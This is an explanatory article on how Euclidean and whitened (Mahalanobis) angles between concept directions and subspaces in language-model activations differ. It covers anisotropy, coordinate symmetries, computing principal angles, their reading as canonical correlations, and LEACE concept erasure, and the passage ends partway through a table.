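# Whitened and Mahalanobis angles between concept subspaces in language-model activations

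## Why the angle between two concepts depends on the inner product

A whitened angle, or Mahalanobis angle, measures how similarly a language model represents two concepts. Researchers often find that a concept, such as happiness versus sadness, corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal vectors. They take a small angle between two such directions as a sign that the model represents the concepts in similar ways. But the angle depends on the choice of inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into one number. The ordinary angle uses the Euclidean inner product, while the whitened angle uses one that accounts for how the model's vectors vary across a body of text. The same two vectors may be 11° apart under one inner product and 90° apart under the other.

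### Activations, directions and covariance

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of d numbers, called the activation. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, d is 4,096, so a ten-token sentence yields ten such vectors at every layer.

A concept direction is a vector along which activations differ when a concept is present or absent. The usual recipe subtracts averages. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, worked with models that produce both text and images, and built an emotion direction from 100 pairs of prompts such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They took the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

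v = (1/N) · [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (h_N⁺ − h_N⁻)]

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the happy and the sad member of pair i, and N is 100. Some concepts, such as language identity, need several directions, and the span of these directions is a concept subspace. Ten languages have ten mean activations, and the differences among them span up to nine dimensions.

A readout direction is the weight vector of a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by taking its dot product with that vector. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained such a probe to identify which of ten languages a text is in. Each language has its own weight vector, and the probe predicts the language with the highest score. A readout direction need not point the same way as the difference of means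 for the same concept, because the probe's weights can also cancel variation unrelated to the concept.

The covariance Σ describes that variation. Given n activations x from some reference data, with mean μ, Σ is the d × d matrix obtained by summing (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over all of them and dividing by n − 1. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, illustrates this with made-up two-dimensional activations whose coordinates have variances 0.9 and 3.5 and a covariance of −0.8. The estimates from 800 such points are 0.95, 3.43 and −0.88.

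The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. In Feucht's example, the variance is largest along (0.27, −0.96), at 3.73, and smallest along the perpendicular direction, at 0.67.

### Two inner products, two angles

Any symmetric matrix G for which uᵀGu is positive for every nonzero u defines an inner product uᵀGv, and with it a cosine:

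cos_G(u, v) = uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) · √(vᵀGv))

The angle between vectors u and v under the inner product uᵀGv is the arccosine of uᵀGv / √((uᵀGu)(vᵀGv)). Setting G = I, the identity matrix, gives the Euclidean angle. Setting G = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the reference data, gives the Mahalanobis inner product and the whitened angle. This angle is called whitened because uᵀΣ⁻¹v equals (Σ^(-1/2)u)ᵀ(Σ^(-1/2)v), so one can also compute it by multiplying every vector by Σ^(-1/2) and taking the Euclidean angle. This map, known as ZCA whitening, makes the covariance of the reference data the identity. Comparing two subspaces requires a list of principal angles instead of a single angle. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues is similar to the Mahalanobis one, but it computes the covariance from the model's output vocabulary matrix instead of from activations.

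*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses this formula to compare two directions in a language model. Their whitened cosine is 0.47 in the first layer, turns negative at layer 10, and averages about −0.20 over layers 27 to 32. Interpreting these values requires knowing how Σ⁻¹ affects the angle between two vectors, which a two-dimensional example can show.

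Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, so that Σ = diag(100, 1). Take u = (10, 1) and v = (10, −1).

- **Euclidean:** uᵀv = 100 − 1 = 99, and both squared lengths are 101. The cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98 and the angle about 11°.
- **Mahalanobis:** uᵀΣ⁻¹v = 100/100 − 1/1 = 0. The angle is 90°.

The Euclidean angle between u = (10, 1) and v = (10, −1) is small because the first coordinate, which they share, is much larger than the second, where they differ. But the standard deviation is 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns u into (1, 1) and v into (1, −1). The agreement and disagreement now have equal size and cancel in the inner product, so the whitened vectors are orthogonal.

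Whitening can also move vectors away from a right angle. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular under the Euclidean inner product. Whitening with the same Σ maps them to (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which have a cosine of −0.98 and an angle of about 169°. The angle grows because the vectors differ only along the low-variance axis, and whitening gives that axis more weight relative to the other.

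### A shared mean and unequal variance

Both inner products would give the same angle if activations spread equally in all directions, because Σ would then be a multiple of the identity. Activations spread unequally, and a few directions usually carry a large part of the variance, a property called anisotropy. Many papers instead use "anisotropy" to mean that the whole cloud of activations sits far from the origin. Both properties make Euclidean cosines between unrelated vectors large, but in different ways, so they need different remedies.

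Take the offset first. Write two unrelated activations as μ + e and μ + f, where e and f are independent deviations from the mean. Their inner product averages ‖μ‖², and their squared length averages ‖μ‖² plus the total variance tr Σ (the sum of the diagonal of Σ). A typical cosine is therefore roughly

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

which approaches 1 as the mean outgrows the spread. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the relevant distances for the average activation of each token type. In GPT-2 these averages lie about 0.8 times ‖μ‖ from their common centre in early and middle layers, and 0.3 times ‖μ‖ at the last layer. By the formula, two unrelated token types then have a cosine of about 0.6 in the earlier layers and 0.9 at the end. Centring, that is subtracting μ from every activation, removes this effect completely.

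Centring does not remove unequal variance across directions. Cosines between unrelated centred vectors average about zero, but how widely individual cosines vary depends on the covariance Σ. If the eigenvectors of Σ carry shares p₁, p₂, … of the total variance, a typical cosine has a size of about √(p₁² + p₂² + …). With equal shares in 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or 0.016. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), the first three components of 169 activations representing demographic groups carry 31%, 20% and 12% of the variance after centring, so a typical cosine between unrelated vectors is roughly 0.4 in size, positive or negative. Only changing the covariance, for example by whitening, reduces this size.

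Mu and Viswanath described a dominant mean and a few dominant components in static word vectors in 2018. Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that activations of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone, with average cosines close to 1 in some layers. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues argued in *IsoScore* (2021) that an average cosine does not measure isotropy, because isotropy is a property of the covariance, and centring drives the average cosine to zero without changing the covariance. The same objection applies to a result in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), where Ono, Ross and Saiki found that ZCA whitening lowered the mean cosine between random GPT-2 vectors from 0.997 to 0.001. Their procedure centres the vectors first, and centring alone would account for most of that fall. The standard deviation of the cosines after whitening is more informative. They report 0.042, while perfectly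 even variance in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would give 0.036.

Holmström and colleagues measured both properties in 21 newer and larger models, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the cosine over 5,000 random pairs of activations and counted how many principal components (eigenvectors of Σ, largest eigenvalue first) cover 98% of the variance. The random-pair cosine exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model, although XGLM-4.5B also dipped to 0.57 partway through. The table shows results for six of the models, each at the layer where its languages overlap most.

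| Model | Dimensions d | Mean cosine of random pairs | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but their variance is distributed very differently. In OPT-6.7B the variance is spread over most of the space, so the high cosine comes from the shared mean, and centring removes it. In Qwen3-8B two components hold nearly all the variance even after centring, though the true number may be one, because the counting procedure never returns fewer than two. The Euclidean angle between two concept directions in Qwen3-8B mostly reflects their projections onto the plane of these two components, unless those projections are very small.

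High cosines also occur outside the middle layers. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports a random-pair cosine of at least 0.74 in every layer of CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder. There is less evidence for the largest models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) covers six frontier-scale models, but only their token embeddings. GPT-OSS-120B's were about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model's.

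The shared mean μ does not affect concept directions, because it cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. Zeng and colleagues found that two random activations of the same kind, text or image, had a cosine of about 0.75 in the middle layers of UniAR, a model with 8 billion parameters. They therefore centred activations before comparing them, and they note that centring leaves difference vectors unchanged. The happy–sad direction from text and the one from images had a cosine of 0.47, against a random-direction baseline of ±0.03. Evenly spread directions in some 4,000 dimensions give about that baseline. When a few components hold most of the variance, unrelated difference vectors can easily exceed it, so 0.47 may be less remarkable than it looks, and this unequal variance is the reason to consider a different inner product for concept angles.

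### How arbitrary the coordinates are

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) gives a second, more general argument against taking Euclidean angles at face value. Suppose a network passes an activation h to a linear layer with weights W, which outputs Wh. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. But the cosine between two directions u and v becomes the cosine between Du and Dv, which is the cosine between u and v under the inner product G = DᵀD.

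If u and v are not multiples of each other, then for any angle strictly between 0° and 180°, some D places them at that angle without changing the network's outputs. Angles in the raw coordinates therefore depend partly on which of many equivalent coordinate systems training happened to produce.

Cain measured the effect in two small networks. In a two-layer network trained on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals, inserting D and its inverse left every prediction the same and changed the raw output scores by at most about 0.000015, but the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.133 on average. Cain also compared the ten nearest neighbours of each activation before and after. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct ones in both lists together, was 0.72. With lists of ten, that overlap means more than eight neighbours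 stayed the same, so about 16% were replaced, rather than the 28% Cain infers. In a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, cosines changed by 0.050 on average and the overlap was again 0.72.

The change in angles depends on how unevenly D stretches space. Cain varied the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, where D is a rotation or reflection, cosines stayed the same. At 20, the CIFAR-10 cosines moved by 0.08 and the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of activations. Whitening also stretches space unevenly. The covariance eigenvalues on Digits ran from 0.015 to 36.6, so Σ^(-1/2) stretches the narrowest direction about 49 times as much as the widest.

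Cain proposes whitening as a standard choice of coordinates, and it does have one property that the Euclidean choice lacks. When D acts on the activations, u becomes Du, v becomes Dv and Σ becomes DΣDᵀ. The changes cancel:

(Du)ᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹(Dv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

So the whitened angle is the same in all equivalent versions of the network. Readout directions transform by the inverse transpose of D, so the inner product that stays fixed for them uses Σ instead of Σ⁻¹. But the cancellation works for the covariance of any reference data, and each choice of data gives its own invariant angle. Invariance therefore rules out the Euclidean angle in Cain's setting but doesn't determine which of the remaining angles to use.

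In both of Cain's experiments, the activation feeds a single linear classifier. Cain acknowledges that this setting is not a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running vector that all layers share. *ARO* (2026) explains that changing the stream's coordinates requires changing every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, so the change cannot be confined to one layer.

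Normalisation restricts the choice further. Before a block reads the stream, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation preserves the length of every vector, so the divisor stays the same. An uneven stretch changes lengths by amounts that depend on direction, which no fixed matrix downstream can undo. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the resulting symmetry, due to Ashkboos and colleagues. It notes that the older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and breaks even the rotational symmetry.

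In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, a single-author company preprint, Sweeney (2026) works out which coordinate changes still preserve a model's outputs when the gains stay separate parameters. RMSNorm models allow reordering coordinates and flipping any of their signs, while LayerNorm models allow reordering and flipping all signs at once. In seven architectures, these allowed changes moved the output scores by no more than 0.00013, whereas independent sign flips in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, moved them by 105.8. Full rotations also preserve the outputs if the gains are first folded into the next linear layer. This folding is exact, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also relies on it.

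Reorderings, sign flips and rotations all satisfy DᵀD = I, so none of them changes a Euclidean cosine. The exact symmetries of the residual stream, where most studies measure concept directions, therefore preserve Euclidean angles, which makes Cain's argument much weaker there. The argument applies fully where one linear map follows another with no nonlinearity between them, as with the value and output matrices inside an attention head. It also applies partly at the gains, because vectors recorded just before a gain generally give different cosines from the same vectors recorded just after it, even though the model computes the same function.

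Stability under these symmetries is only a weak reason to prefer the Euclidean angle. A layer that multiplies the normalised stream by W maps u and v to Wu and Wv. The angle between Wu and Wv is the angle between u and v under the inner product G = WᵀW, which differs from layer to layer. The architecture does not force G to be the identity, which would give the Euclidean angle, or Σ⁻¹, which would give the whitened angle. Anyone who reports a Euclidean angle should therefore explain why they chose it. The same applies to the whitened angle, since the argument from coordinates does not justify that choice either.

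## Computing whitened principal angles, and what they measure

The choice of inner product has to rest on what each angle measures, because arguments about coordinates do not settle it. The cosine of the whitened angle is the correlation, over the reference data, between the scores of the best linear readouts for the two concepts. When several directions encode a concept, there are several angles instead of one, and the cosine of each is also a correlation.

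### Principal angles

Two planes in a space of many dimensions can share one direction and be perpendicular otherwise. No single angle describes such a pair, as *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) points out, so mathematicians use a list of principal angles. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, define the list one angle at a time. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other:

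cos θ₁ = max uᵀv, over unit vectors u in one subspace and v in the other

Let u₁ and v₁ be a pair that reaches this maximum. The angle θ₂ comes from the same maximization, restricted to vectors u perpendicular to u₁ and vectors v perpendicular to v₁. Later angles follow in the same way until the smaller subspace has no directions left, so subspaces of p and q dimensions have min(p, q) principal angles.

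Principal angles lie between 0° and 90°, because a subspace that contains v also contains −v. So two directions 169° apart are 11° apart when treated as one-dimensional subspaces. For a concept with two poles, such as happy versus sad, the signed cosine is a better measure to report.

Principal angles can be computed directly, without searching for the maximising vectors. Björck and Golub proved that if the columns of Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases (perpendicular vectors of length 1) of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B. Knyazev and Argentati (2002), in *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product*, generalised the computation to any inner product uᵀGv with G symmetric and positive definite. "Unit length" and "perpendicular" are then defined by G. Whitened principal angles are the case G = Σ⁻¹.

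The number of zero angles does not depend on G, because it equals the dimension of the intersection of the two subspaces, and that intersection is the same under any inner product. Whitening can therefore change the nonzero angles, but it cannot create or remove a direction that two concepts share exactly.

### The algorithm

Put the directions that span the first concept subspace into the columns of a d × p matrix A, and those of the second into a d × q matrix B. The computation has four steps:

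1. Whiten both bases, giving Σ^(-1/2)A and Σ^(-1/2)B.
2. Orthonormalise the columns of each whitened matrix, for example by a QR decomposition, giving Q_A and Q_B.
3. Compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of Q_AᵀQ_B.
4. Set θₖ = arccos σₖ.

Whitening has to come before orthonormalising, because columns that are orthonormal in the raw coordinates are generally no longer orthonormal after multiplication by Σ^(-1/2). If U and V are orthonormal bases computed in the raw coordinates, the singular values of UᵀΣ⁻¹V are therefore generally not cosines and can exceed 1.

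An equivalent form avoids the matrix square root. Solve the linear systems ΣX = A and ΣY = B, so that X = Σ⁻¹A and Y = Σ⁻¹B. The products AᵀX, BᵀY and AᵀY then hold every whitened inner product within and between the two bases. Factor the first two by Cholesky decomposition, AᵀX = R_AᵀR_A and BᵀY = R_BᵀR_B, with R_A and R_B upper triangular. The cosines are the singular values of

(R_Aᵀ)⁻¹ (AᵀΣ⁻¹B) R_B⁻¹

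This form needs only a routine that solves systems with Σ, which helps when d is large or Σ has a special structure. Knyazev's MATLAB function *subspacea* accepts such a routine in place of the matrix that defines the inner product.

The solve form is less accurate for small angles because it computes AᵀΣ⁻¹A, which squares the condition number of the whitened basis. Björck and Golub warn that this step loses information that later steps cannot recover. The solve form also gives only cosines, which hardly change when θ is near zero, since cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2 there. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, the cosine of any angle below about 3.6° rounds to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the limit is about 0.014°.

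The safer route is to whiten, orthonormalise, and get small angles from their sines. When q ≤ p, the sines are the singular values of

Q_B − Q_A(Q_AᵀQ_B)

which is the part of the second basis that lies outside the first subspace. Knyazev and Argentati observed that the popular programs of their time computed only cosines, and they recommended combining the two, with sines for small angles and cosines for large ones. One can still avoid the matrix square root on this route by factoring Σ = LLᵀ with L lower triangular and solving LÃ = A. The columns of Ã are whitened, and no step forms AᵀΣ⁻¹A. In Python, the function `subspace_angles` from SciPy takes two bases but no covariance, so the user must whiten the bases first. It returns the largest angle first.

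The directions in A and B are estimates, and their error usually matters more than rounding. Björck and Golub show that if the two matrices have relative errors ε_A and ε_B and condition numbers κ_A and κ_B, a principal angle moves by at most about √2·(ε_Aκ_A + ε_Bκ_B) radians. For whitened angles, κ_A and κ_B are the condition numbers of the whitened bases. If two whitened directions in A have unit length and a cosine of 0.99, κ_A is about 14, and a 1% error in A alone can move a principal angle by up to 11°. Error in the estimate of Σ adds to this.

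The extreme case is a basis with a redundant column. For example, ten centred language means span only nine dimensions, but a plain QR decomposition of all ten still returns ten orthonormal columns, and the last is made of rounding error. Dropping one column, or discarding directions with near-zero singular values, prevents this.

### An example in four dimensions

Let Σ = diag(100, 1, 1, 1) and take two planes:

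- A is the span of (10, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0).
- B is the span of (10, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

The basis vectors of each plane are already perpendicular, so orthonormalising only divides them by their lengths. The matrix Q_AᵀQ_B is diagonal with entries 99/101 ≈ 0.98 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the Euclidean principal angles are about 11° and 45°.

Whitening divides the first coordinate by its standard deviation, 10. A becomes the span of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and B becomes the span of (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The diagonal entries are now 0 and 1/√2, so the principal angles are 45° and 90°.

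The solve form gives the same result. Here AᵀΣ⁻¹A = diag(2, 1), BᵀΣ⁻¹B = diag(2, 2) and AᵀΣ⁻¹B = diag(0, 1), so the cosines are 0/√(2·2) = 0 and 1/√(1·2) ≈ 0.71.

Whitening increases the angle between one pair from 11° to 90°, as it did in two dimensions. The pair (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) stays at 45° because whitening leaves the last three coordinates unchanged. Sorting the angles then moves this pair from second to first, so comparing the lists position by position would wrongly suggest changes from 11° to 45° and from 45° to 90°. The k-th angles under two inner products may thus belong to different directions, which can be identified only from the principal vectors uₖ and vₖ.

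### Why the kind of whitening does not matter

Software offers several kinds of whitening, and papers do not always state which they used. For angles it makes no difference. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, start from the definition of whitening, WΣWᵀ = I, which is the same as WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Every matrix that satisfies it has the form W = QΣ^(-1/2), where Q is orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The common choices, with U holding the eigenvectors of Σ and Λ its eigenvalues, are:

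| Whitening | Matrix W | Q |
|---|---|---|
| ZCA | Σ^(-1/2) = UΛ^(-1/2)Uᵀ | I |
| PCA | Λ^(-1/2)Uᵀ | Uᵀ |
| Cholesky | Lᵀ, where LLᵀ = Σ⁻¹ | LᵀΣ^(1/2) |

For every whitening matrix W, (WA)ᵀ(WB) = AᵀWᵀWB = AᵀΣ⁻¹B. The inner products among the whitened vectors therefore don't depend on the orthogonal matrix Q, so every choice of W gives the same principal angles.

ZCA is the whitening transform that changes the data least. Kessy and colleagues write the average squared distance between the centred activations before and after whitening as d + tr Σ − 2 tr(QΣ^(1/2)), where only the last term depends on Q. In the eigenvector basis of Σ, that trace is a sum of the standard deviations √λᵢ, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of an orthogonal matrix. These entries are at most 1, and they all equal 1 only when the matrix is the identity. The distance is therefore smallest at Q = I, which is ZCA.

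Closeness to the original data matters when someone looks at individual coordinates. For example, in *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020), people can still recognise images after ZCA whitening but not after PCA whitening. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) show that a different rotation is sometimes more useful. They used PCA to whiten 50,000 word vectors from each of seven languages, then rotated each set by independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. After the rotation, single axes had readable meanings (one had high values for "dishes", "meat" and "noodles"), and axes from different languages matched much better than the PCA axes did. The rotation did not change the angle between any two vectors of the same language, so this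 difference would not have shown up in an analysis of angles alone.

The choice between PCA and ZCA whitening can also matter when a study fits the whitening more than once. Eigenvectors have no fixed sign, so two runs of PCA whitening on nearly identical data may give some coordinates opposite signs. Vectors whitened in different runs are then not comparable. ZCA avoids this problem because any sign change appears in both U and Uᵀ in UΛ^(-1/2)Uᵀ and cancels. The simplest precaution is to whiten both subspaces with the same matrix W.

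Other variants change the angles because they replace Σ. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) lists three reference matrices for symmetric whitening: the covariance Σ, the uncentred matrix Σ + μμᵀ, and the correlation matrix. The correlation matrix gives the usual angles only if one first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

Whitening with an uncentred matrix, computed without subtracting the mean μ, shrinks components along the whitened mean m = Σ^(-1/2)μ by a factor of √(1 + ‖m‖²) compared with proper whitening. If ‖m‖ = 10, vectors lose about 90% of their component along m, and two concepts that differ mainly along m will seem more alike than they are. Feucht notes that ROME, a 2022 method for editing facts stored in a model, uses an uncentred matrix computed from 100,000 internal vectors. Anyone who reuses such a matrix to compute angles should centre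 it first.

### Displacements and readouts

The formula with Σ⁻¹ applies to displacements, which are directions along which activations move, such as differences of class means. A readout direction w is used only to compute the score wᵀx from an activation x, so it requires a different formula.

Whitening with W turns a displacement δ into Wδ but a readout w into (Wᵀ)⁻¹w, which keeps every score the same. The inner products after whitening are therefore

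- δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂ for two displacements,
- w₁ᵀΣw₂ for two readouts.

Mixing up the inner products for displacements (Σ⁻¹) and readout weights (Σ) can reverse a conclusion. For example, with Σ = diag(100, 1), the displacements (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a whitened angle of 90°. Their best linear readouts, derived below, have weights Σ⁻¹δ, which are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). The inner product of these weights under Σ is 0.1·0.1·100 − 1·1 = 0, so their angle is also 90°. Their Euclidean angle, however, is 169°, and whitening them with Σ⁻¹, as if they were displacements, gives 179°. From that last angle, one might conclude that the model represents the two concepts as almost exact opposites, even though the two readouts' scores are uncorrelated.

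The error is this large because each readout already contains a factor of Σ⁻¹, so applying Σ⁻¹ again gives δ₁ᵀΣ⁻³δ₂. A direction with a hundredth of the typical variance then gets a million times the weight of a typical direction, when it should get a hundred times the weight.

Probes trained on whitened activations already have weights in whitened coordinates, so the ordinary Euclidean angle between those weights is the right one. A softmax probe over several classes has one weight vector per class, but adding the same vector to all of them leaves its predictions unchanged, so only differences between class weights, such as French minus German, have a definite angle.

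The causal inner product of Park and colleagues is not an exception, even though it applies an inverse covariance to rows of the unembedding matrix, which are readouts. The covariance in their formula is that of the rows themselves, so the rows take the role that activations have here.

### The whitened cosine as a correlation

Over the reference data, the scores w₁ᵀx and w₂ᵀx have covariance w₁ᵀΣw₂ and variances w₁ᵀΣw₁ and w₂ᵀΣw₂. The cosine between the readouts w₁ and w₂ under the Σ inner product is therefore the correlation between their scores. This holds for any two linear probes, regardless of their accuracy.

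For displacements, one first has to find the matching readout. Let δ be the difference between two class means. A useful readout w puts the classes far apart compared with the overall spread of its scores, so it makes the ratio

|wᵀδ| / √(wᵀΣw)

large. The numerator equals |(Σ^(1/2)w)ᵀ(Σ^(-1/2)δ)|, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most √(wᵀΣw)·√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The ratio therefore never exceeds √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the length of δ after whitening. It reaches that value when Σ^(1/2)w is a multiple of Σ^(-1/2)δ, that is, when w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ.

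Now take two displacements and their best readouts, w₁ = Σ⁻¹δ₁ and w₂ = Σ⁻¹δ₂. The covariance of their scores is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ = δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹δ₂ = δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂

and the variances are δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₁ and δ₂ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives exactly the whitened cosine of δ₁ and δ₂.

A whitened angle of 90° thus means that the best linear scores for the two concepts are uncorrelated across the reference texts. The scores can still be dependent, and the model may not compute the concepts separately. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* reports an average whitened cosine of −0.20. If both of its directions are displacements, one score explains about 4% of the variance of the other.

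The sign of the correlation depends on how the displacements were obtained. Suppose half of the texts are French and half English, half are formal and half informal, and 80% of the French texts are formal while 80% of the English texts are informal. Coding each property as +1 or −1 gives a correlation of 0.6 between them. Suppose also that an activation is a·u + b·v, where a codes formality, b codes language, and u and v are fixed, non-parallel directions.

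Subtracting the average of the informal texts from the average of the formal ones gives a multiple of u + 0.6v, because formal texts are mostly French. The same method gives a multiple of 0.6u + v for language, and the whitened cosine between the two directions is +0.6. Matched pairs of texts that differ in only one property give u and v themselves, whose whitened cosine is −0.6. The best readout for u gives the score a − 0.6b, which corrects for language, and the best readout for v gives b − 0.6a. These two scores are negatively correlated. Neither cosine depends on the Euclidean angle between u and v. Real activations contain much other variation, which changes the numbers, but the example shows that the whitened angle can be 53° or 127° for the same model and texts, depending on how the directions are estimated.

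The cosines of the whitened principal angles between two subspaces are canonical correlations, which Hotelling introduced in 1936 to relate two sets of variables, such as children's reading scores and arithmetic scores. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of one set and any weighted sum of the other. Each later one is the highest correlation between weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those already chosen. Here, the two sets of variables are the readout scores AᵀΣ⁻¹x and BᵀΣ⁻¹x. Their covariance matrices are AᵀΣ⁻¹A and BᵀΣ⁻¹B, and their cross-covariance is AᵀΣ⁻¹B. The solve form of the algorithm uses these same three matrices, so the cosines it computes are the canonical correlations between the readout scores.

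Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, warn that a high canonical correlation shows only that two transformed sets of measurements agree, and that the transformations can produce the agreement when there are many to choose from. Concept subspaces are especially prone to this problem because both sets of readout scores are linear functions of the same activation, whereas Hotelling's reading and arithmetic scores came from separate tests. Anything that affects both sets, such as the length of the text, raises the correlation. If the dimensions of the two subspaces add up to more than d, the subspaces must share a direction, so at least one canonical correlation equals 1 whatever the concepts are.

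### Mass-mean probing and concept erasure

Mass-mean probing, by Marks and Tegmark, is one of two methods from 2023 that use displacements and readouts together. It takes the difference of class means, δ, as the concept direction. Feucht contrasts this with using the decision boundary that a logistic regression finds. For classifying texts that resemble the training data, a second version of the method scores activations with Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance. The same probe therefore provides both a displacement, δ, and a readout, Σ⁻¹δ, so anyone who compares two mass-mean probes has to know whether each published vector is δ or Σ⁻¹δ.

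LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues, removes a concept from activations so that no linear probe can recover it. It does so by making the class means equal while moving the activations as little as possible on average. For a concept with two classes, the method replaces each activation x by

x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The readout Σ⁻¹δ determines how much of the displacement δ to subtract from x. This is the same as whitening x, removing its component along the whitened δ, and undoing the whitening.

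When LEACE erases a concept with displacement δ, it changes a second concept's displacement δ₂ by an amount proportional to δᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂, which is zero when the whitened angle between them is 90°. In the earlier example, with δ = (10, 1), δ₂ = (10, −1) and Σ = diag(100, 1), LEACE leaves δ₂ unchanged. An ordinary perpendicular projection that removes δ turns δ₂ into about (0.2, −2), so a later layer that reads the first coordinate would lose 98% of the second concept's signal there. Feucht describes the same problem with gender and income, where removing gender by direct projection can also destroy much of the variation in income level.

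This difference would not affect a newly trained probe, because both projections remove exactly the direction δ, and a new readout can compensate for any other difference between them. The whitened angle also determines how well such a probe can separate the classes of the second concept. Any readout unaffected by the first concept must satisfy wᵀδ = 0, so in whitened coordinates it can use only the part of the second displacement perpendicular to the first, which has sin θ times the full length. The best separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations of the score over the original data, therefore falls to sin θ times its earlier value. At a whitened cosine of 0.6, 80% of the separation remains, and at 0.1, more than 99% remains.

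### Whitening a subspace or refitting it

Researchers often build a concept subspace by taking many vectors, such as the mean activations of ten languages, and keeping only the top few principal components. To compute whitened angles, they can either choose the components in the raw coordinates and whiten the resulting basis, or whiten all the vectors first and then choose the top components. The two methods generally give different subspaces.

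Suppose the class means have variance 20 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second, while the activations as a whole have variances 100 and 1. The top component of the raw class means is the first axis, and whitening rescales a vector along that axis without changing its direction. If we whiten the class means before finding the top component, their variances become 20/100 = 0.2 and 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the top component is the second axis. The two procedures therefore give subspaces at 90° to each other from the same data and covariance.

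Choosing components in the raw coordinates keeps the differences between classes that are largest in absolute terms. Refitting after whitening keeps those that are largest relative to the overall spread, which is the criterion of linear discriminant analysis. Either may suit a given question, but a comparison of Euclidean and whitened angles should hold the subspace fixed. Otherwise a change in the angle may come from either the new inner product or the new choice of components. Keeping all the components avoids this problem, because whitening the span of the class means gives the span of the whitened class means.

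Refitting fails altogether on the reference data, because whitening gives them equal variance in every direction and leaves no top components to find. A program will still return components, but rounding error determines which ones.

### Scores that summarise the angles

Most comparisons reduce the list of angles to one number. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) describes the smallest angle as the closest alignment between two subspaces and the largest as the worst-case misalignment. A common alternative is the mean squared cosine, (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k with k = min(p, q). It equals the sum of the squared entries of Q_AᵀQ_B, divided by k, so it needs no singular values. For the two planes in four dimensions, the scores are:

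| Score | Euclidean | Whitened |
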